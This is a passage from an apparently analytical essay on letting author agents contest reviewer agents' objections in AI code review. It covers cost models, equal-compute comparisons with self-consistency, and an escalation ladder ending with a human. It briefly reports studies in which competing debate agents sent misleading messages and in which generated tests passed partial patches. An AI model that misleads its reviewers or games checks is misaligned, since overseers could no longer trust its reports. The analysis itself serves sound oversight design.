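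| Third-party adjudication | Wrongful acceptance | Wrongful rejection | One or two per dispute | Not measured for a model, often hours for a person | A capable model that can run the code, or a person who knows the system | Both error rates measured, but on quiz questions and students' code |

The estimated delay for a person comes from Cloudflare, where the median wait for a first review was often several hours before the company automated that step.

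Every protocol can lead to more valid objections being rejected, because each gives somebody a new way to dismiss an objection. Whether a protocol is worthwhile depends on how harmful that error is compared with upholding an invalid objection.

### Pricing the errors

Suppose a wrongful acceptance does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful rejection does 3, because a defect left in the code is worse than a needless edit. With these values, the acceptance threshold from earlier falls to 25%. The protocol is the one from the worked example, in which the author accepts 90% of right objections and 25% of wrong ones.

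| 100 objections | Cost of accepting all | Cost with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 40 wrong | 40 × 1 = 40 | 10 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 28 |
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2.5 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 29.5 |

The protocol reduces the cost by 30% with the first reviewer but almost triples it with the second. The second reviewer makes few wrong objections for the protocol to stop and many right ones that it can discard by mistake. Letting author agents contest objections can therefore do harm when the reviewer is nearly always right.

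The same reasoning gives the most a team should pay. Let *r* be the reviewer's precision, *b* the share of wrong objections that the protocol stops, and *w* the share of right ones that it loses. *A* and *R* are the costs of a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful rejection. Compared with accepting everything, the protocol saves an average of

*V* = (1 − *r*)*bA* − *rwR*

per objection. If model calls, delay and people's time cost more than *V*, the protocol isn't worth using. In the example, *V* is 0.75 − 1.05*r*, which is 0.12 when precision is 60%, zero at about 71%, and −0.195 at 90%. If a needless edit wastes $25 of an engineer's time, the team should pay up to $3 per objection with the first reviewer. Cloudflare's judging step, at roughly 60 cents per review, would easily fit within that. With the second reviewer, the team should turn the protocol down even if it is free.

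Whether a protocol is worth using depends as much on the harm from each kind of error as on the reviewer's precision. For a payment system that has worked for years, a needless edit might count as 3 units of harm and a minor missed defect as 1. The same protocol would then be worth using if the reviewer's precision were below about 96%.

The precision of deployed reviewers falls on both sides of the 71% line. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a precision of 75% for a system at ByteDance. At Ericsson, developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct, but only 69% of those important enough to fix. If "right" means correct, the example protocol would lose 0.26 per objection at Ericsson. If it means correct and worth fixing, precision is about 66% and the protocol would gain 0.05. A team therefore has to decide what counts as a right objection before it can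 tell whether contests are worthwhile.

The example used invented error rates, and rates from real experiments look less favourable. The next table applies some of the experimental rates to 60 right and 40 wrong objections, at the original prices.

| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40 |
| Strict failing-test rule with GPT-5.6 Sol, if it stops every wrong objection | 60 |
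| Typical model judge in the study by Jain and colleagues | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in that study | 48 |
| Bui's coding agent without a private record | 66 |
| Bui's coding agent with a private record | 88 |

The typical judge does best because it rejects few correct objections, although it also accepts most of the wrong ones. Bui's private record slightly reduces total errors, from about 46 to 42, but more of them are rejections of correct objections, which cost more. Those two rows are based on only about 50 objections each, so the exact costs are uncertain.

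Improving the reviewer may be a better use of the money. If its precision rises from 60% to 90%, accepting every objection costs 10 instead of 40, which saves 30, compared with 12 for the protocol. There is often room for improvement. Cloudflare found that a simple early version of its reviewer invented syntax errors and suggested error handling for functions that already had it. But a reviewer can also become more precise by objecting only to obvious defects, and this calculation leaves out the cost of the defects it then misses.

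### Do the gains survive at equal compute?

Contest protocols use extra model calls, which often help however a team uses them. A fair test therefore compares a protocol with a simpler method that uses the same number of calls. The usual choice is self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times independently and the most common answer is selected. For code, a team could instead have the author agent write several patches and use tests to choose one.

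Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent on SWE-bench Verified. Several attempts by the unreviewed agent might have solved as many issues, but Qiu and Gill didn't make that comparison.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate between agents with simpler methods on seven sets of questions, using GPT-3.5. Debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency. One debate method, Multi-Persona, requires a "devil" agent to disagree with the first agent even when the first agent is right, and the final answers were less accurate than the first agent's. Adjusting how readily the agents agreed improved the method considerably. A reviewer agent instructed to find a fault in every patch could likewise make patches worse.

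Later results are mostly similar. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could combine several independent answers. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the counts may overstate how often such leads disappear.

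In *PACE*'s experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 exam questions and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Unanimous errors are a particular problem for review, where agreement often ends the dispute. When the debaters received messages about unrelated questions instead, they still got 55.0% right, so the content of the debate apparently added little.

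*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) likewise found no advantage for debate over nine independent answers across 23 models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a single Qwen model told to work carefully and verify its answer got 66.7% of one set of hard questions right with 619 tokens, while debate got 60.7% right with 17,401.

Some evidence favours multi-agent systems. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, at comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency. Mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines answers from several others, scored 2.7 points higher. Models did worse when they revised their own answers than when they answered once, even though revising used more compute.

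"Equal compute" also depends on what the experimenters count. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a sequential pipeline beat a single agent by 46.2% to 33.3% when each had a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens. But the pipeline wrote nearly four times as many visible words, which the budget didn't include. With budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent scored higher.

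*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that take many steps. Even with the maximum number of steps matched, coordination added between 58% and 515% to the single agent's token use. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agents solved 52.2% of issues on average and the teams between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each model attempted only 20 issues per arrangement, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

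Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower success once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results and the threshold doesn't reflect how much the task matters. A centrally coordinated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, which divides into separate pieces, but the work of checking one disputed objection can rarely be divided that way.

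Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) provide the closest comparison for code review in *When Single Agent Is Enough*. They used GPT-4o mini to run two pairs of review systems on 328 Java changes and had model judges rate the comments.

| System | Tokens per review | Fully accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialist agents (Hydra Reviewer) | 47,222 | 48.6% | 21.0% | 30.4% |
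| The same instructions in one prompt | 1,610 | 55.8% | 15.4% | 28.8% |
| Several agents with tools | 35,031 | 74.9% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| One agent with all the tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 25.7% | 10.7% |

The very unequal budgets strengthen the result for the first pair, because the system with the smaller budget did at least as well. The result for the second pair is less clear, because the team wrote more comments that were fully accurate but also more that were inaccurate. The model is old, and no author agent disputed any comments, so the study shows that specialist reviewers may be a poor use of tokens but provides little evidence about contests.

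No trial seems to have compared a complete contest protocol with alternatives at equal compute. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers mostly choose debate designs by convention, and it leaves cost-aware comparisons to future work. A useful trial would compare a contest, a second independent review, and extra attempts by the author, using the same number of tokens for each.

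### When is an exchange worth its tokens?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also works out what happens over several rounds of exchange. The author described earlier repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, so revision helps only if its accuracy is below 75%. If those rates stay constant, each round moves its accuracy closer to 75%, whether it starts above or below that level. An author that starts at 80% falls to 76.8% after two rounds.

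With an outside check, the same author can gain from the exchange. If a test suite lets through 80% of the good edits and only 10% of the bad ones, the share of good edits among those that pass rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.01) = 96%. This is a strong reason to spend the budget on tests and on comparing versions before longer arguments.

Exchanges can also help when the agents run on different models, or when each has information the others lack. But sharing that information directly may work much better than debating it. When the *PACE* experiment split the evidence among five agents, their debates reached the right answer 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. One copy of the same model, given all the evidence, got 92.5% right. So if the user asked the author agent to reject old dates, the harness should put that request in the reviewer's prompt.

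### An order of use, from cheap to dear

These results suggest starting with the cheapest protection and moving to the next step only when a dispute needs it. The order below is inferred from separate studies, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Condition that triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission to decline | Any objection | The author may decline with a reason, but the objection stays open |
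| 2. Evidence required | The author declines | The reviewer supplies a failing test or cites a clause or line, and the author answers once |
| 3. Re-verification | The evidence doesn't settle the objection, or the author has revised the work | A fresh checker examines an unsettled objection, and the harness compares any revision with the original |
| 4. Adjudication | The checker's finding conflicts with evidence from either side | A third agent that can run the code rules on both positions, in both orders |
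| 5. A person | The ruling changes with the order, the dispute is about what the work is for, or a mistake could expose or delete data | Someone who knows the system decides |

Letting the author decline an objection costs almost nothing, but it is risky if declining also closes the objection. When the reviewer's precision is above the break-even level, the author should have to supply evidence to decline.

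The second step allows only one answer because *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. If several reviewers object, the harness should merge their objections first. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), coding teams averaged 6.1 messages per run with two agents and 71.3 with eight, while the number of file edits barely changed.

The instructions for this step shouldn't reward either side for winning or for reaching agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competing agents sent misleading messages, while agents that sought consensus dropped useful disagreements. Agents instructed to collaborate by sending truthful, informative messages detected errors better.

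A passing test should close an objection only if it covers everything alleged in the objection. Guo and colleagues describe a Django issue for which a generated test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's patch. The generated test had checked only part of the required behaviour, and the patch still failed the official tests.

Combining the second and third steps could avoid the main weakness of each. With 60 right and 40 wrong objections, the strict failing-test rule rejected 20 right ones, at a cost of 60. If those 20 and the 40 wrong ones go instead to a fresh checker that is right 80% of the time, it rejects four of the right objections and upholds eight of the wrong ones, for a total cost of 4 × 3 + 8 = 20. Using the same checker alone on all 100 objections would cost 44, slightly more than accepting everything. The combination beats accepting everything as long as the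 checker is right more than 60% of the time. But objections that nobody can test are probably harder to judge, so a team should measure the checker's accuracy on those.

An author agent that gives in too easily never declines an objection, so it never triggers the second step. The harness should therefore compare every revision with the original, even when nobody has disputed the objection.

Most of the money may go on the few disputes that reach a person. Suppose that, out of 100 objections, 40 reach the second step at 25 cents each, 16 need a fresh checker at 5 cents each, six need an adjudicator at 10 cents each, and two go to a person at $20 each. The total is $51.40, including $40 for the person's time. If the sequence achieved the error rates in the first example, it would pay for itself whenever a needless edit cost more than about $4.30.
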